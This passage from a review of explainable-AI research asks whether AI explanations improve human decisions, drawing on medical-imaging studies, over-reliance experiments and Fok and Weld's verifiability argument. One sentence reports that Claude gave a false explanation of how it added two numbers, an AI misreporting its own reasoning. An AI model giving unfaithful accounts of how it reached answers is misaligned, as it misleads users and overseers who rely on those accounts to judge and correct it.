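Baer and colleagues gave every group explanations and didn't measure whether people accepted or rejected the AI's answers. Their AI always followed the right rule, so the experiment can't show whether people notice when a faithful explanation reveals a bad rule, which is closer to what Jabbour's clinicians faced.

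### Reviews and more positive results

Good evidence from medicine is limited. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heat map. The prediction improved accuracy significantly, but adding the heat map brought no significant further improvement.

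Another of the eight studies tested different explanation methods on 118 people without medical expertise. Counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change to get a different answer, scored higher than two other methods on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The result is encouraging for the design of explanations, but higher trust is only useful if people still catch errors.

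*Engaging with AI* (2025) found that written explanations made no significant difference to how well people's reliance on the AI matched its correctness. Showing the AI's confidence significantly improved that match. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested people checking information an AI had extracted from documents. Explanations from a language model let them work quickly but made them less likely to detect errors, and preliminary evidence suggested that this harm was greater for complex answers.

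Making people more cautious isn't enough to make them rely on models wisely. Cognitive forcing, for example, makes people think about a case before they accept the AI's advice. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which this and other interventions reduced over-reliance without improving appropriate reliance. This is probably because people also rejected more of the AI's right answers.

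Some results are positive. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* tested people without medical training on radiology reports. When a person and the AI were both wrong, the person sometimes switched to the correct judgement after seeing the AI's explanation. An explanation can therefore prompt someone to reconsider instead of just persuading them to agree with the AI.

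*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports a benefit, but its participants received only correct advice. An explanation that made people accept all advice would have improved their accuracy just as well.

### Answers that are easy to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only when they make it easier to check whether the answer is right. Its main example is a maze. Suppose an AI says there is a route to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze herself or trust the AI. If the AI draws the route, she can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

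With such explanations, even a poor AI can be useful. Suppose the AI is right with probability a, and a person working alone is right with probability h, whether or not the AI is right. If she can always recognise a right answer and solves the problem herself otherwise, her accuracy is

a + (1 − a)h

Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right 10% of the time. Working with it, a person who is right 80% of the time alone would be right 82% of the time, and a person who is right 50% of the time alone would reach 55%.

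Highlighted words help readers check an AI's answers to only some questions. If an AI gives Einstein's birthplace as Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that states this, the reader can check the answer at once. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may call the film terrible elsewhere.

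On this view, even an unfaithful explanation can help. Claude gave a false explanation of how it added 36 and 59, but anyone who follows the steps it described can confirm that the answer is 95.

Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 tasks from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer, people and AI together did better than either did alone. The same was true in three of the other 24, but in those three it was also true when people saw just the AI's answer and confidence.

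That pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations made checking possible, and the distinction isn't obvious. They put short arguments for answers to logic questions in one group and interactive explanations for other multiple-choice questions in the other. One of their five successes, a study of a quiz game, is also doubtful, because Bansal and colleagues list what appears to be the same study as a case where the AI did better alone.

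An experiment that varied how much effort it took to check the AI's answers provides better evidence. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) found that explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard to do without them. Over-reliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand and fell when people could earn a bonus for correct answers. The researchers infer that over-reliance is partly a choice people make when checking isn't worth the effort.

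Palod and colleagues' results partly fit this account. When participants said they already knew the answer to a problem, they judged the AI correctly 80.0% of the time after seeing only its answer, and none of the explanations improved on that. When they said they couldn't solve the problem, they scored 46.7% with the answer alone and between 51.2% and 58.9% with explanations. Some may have been able to check steps they couldn't have worked out themselves. But 58.9% is not much better than guessing, so checking was still difficult.

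The account also explains why explanations of medical models so often disappoint. A heat map can't confirm a diagnosis. At best it reveals that the model had a bad reason for the diagnosis, which may still be right. For example, if a map shows that the invented pneumonia classifier relies on the scanner marker, a doctor might ignore the classifier and make her own diagnoses with 80% accuracy. She would do much better than the classifier's 50% at the second hospital, but worse than its 90% at the first.

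Predictions about the future are even harder to check, because some of what determines the outcome isn't in the data. For this reason, Fok and Weld question the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. If two loan applicants have identical records, an AI should make the same prediction for both, but one may repay and the other default. The usual definition would require the lender to accept one prediction and reject the other, though nothing distinguishes them beforehand. Fok and Weld propose judging reliance by whether people follow the AI when they can expect it to do better than they would. To form that expectation, the doctor in the pneumonia example needs to know both the classifier's rule and its accuracy at her own hospital.

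### Developers and auditors

These experiments mostly test people who judge one answer at a time, often quickly. In Bansal and colleagues' study, participants took about 17 seconds per review. Developers and auditors, by contrast, can treat an explanation as a hypothesis about the model and spend days testing it. Lapuschkin and colleagues, for example, could test their suspicion about the tag on horse pictures by editing pictures, and what they learned applied to every picture with a tag.

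Fok and Weld exclude debugging and auditing from their argument, and accept that faithful explanations may help there. Orgad and colleagues would judge an explanation meant for users by whether it improves people's decisions. If developers want to use an explanation to change a model, they would test whether intervening on the components it identifies changes the target behaviour as predicted without affecting unrelated behaviour.

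An explanation could therefore help a hospital even if it is useless to most of the doctors there. Suppose 50 doctors each see heat maps that highlight a scanner marker, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it. If they act independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 99.5% (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). The hospital could then test whether the classifier relies on the marker, but it would need someone to collect the reports and run the test.

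Expertise doesn't prevent over-reliance either. Bansal and colleagues cite research in which explanations led data scientists to trust models too much when deciding whether to deploy them. A developer who accepts a heat map because it looks sensible, without testing it, has no better evidence than the doctor does.
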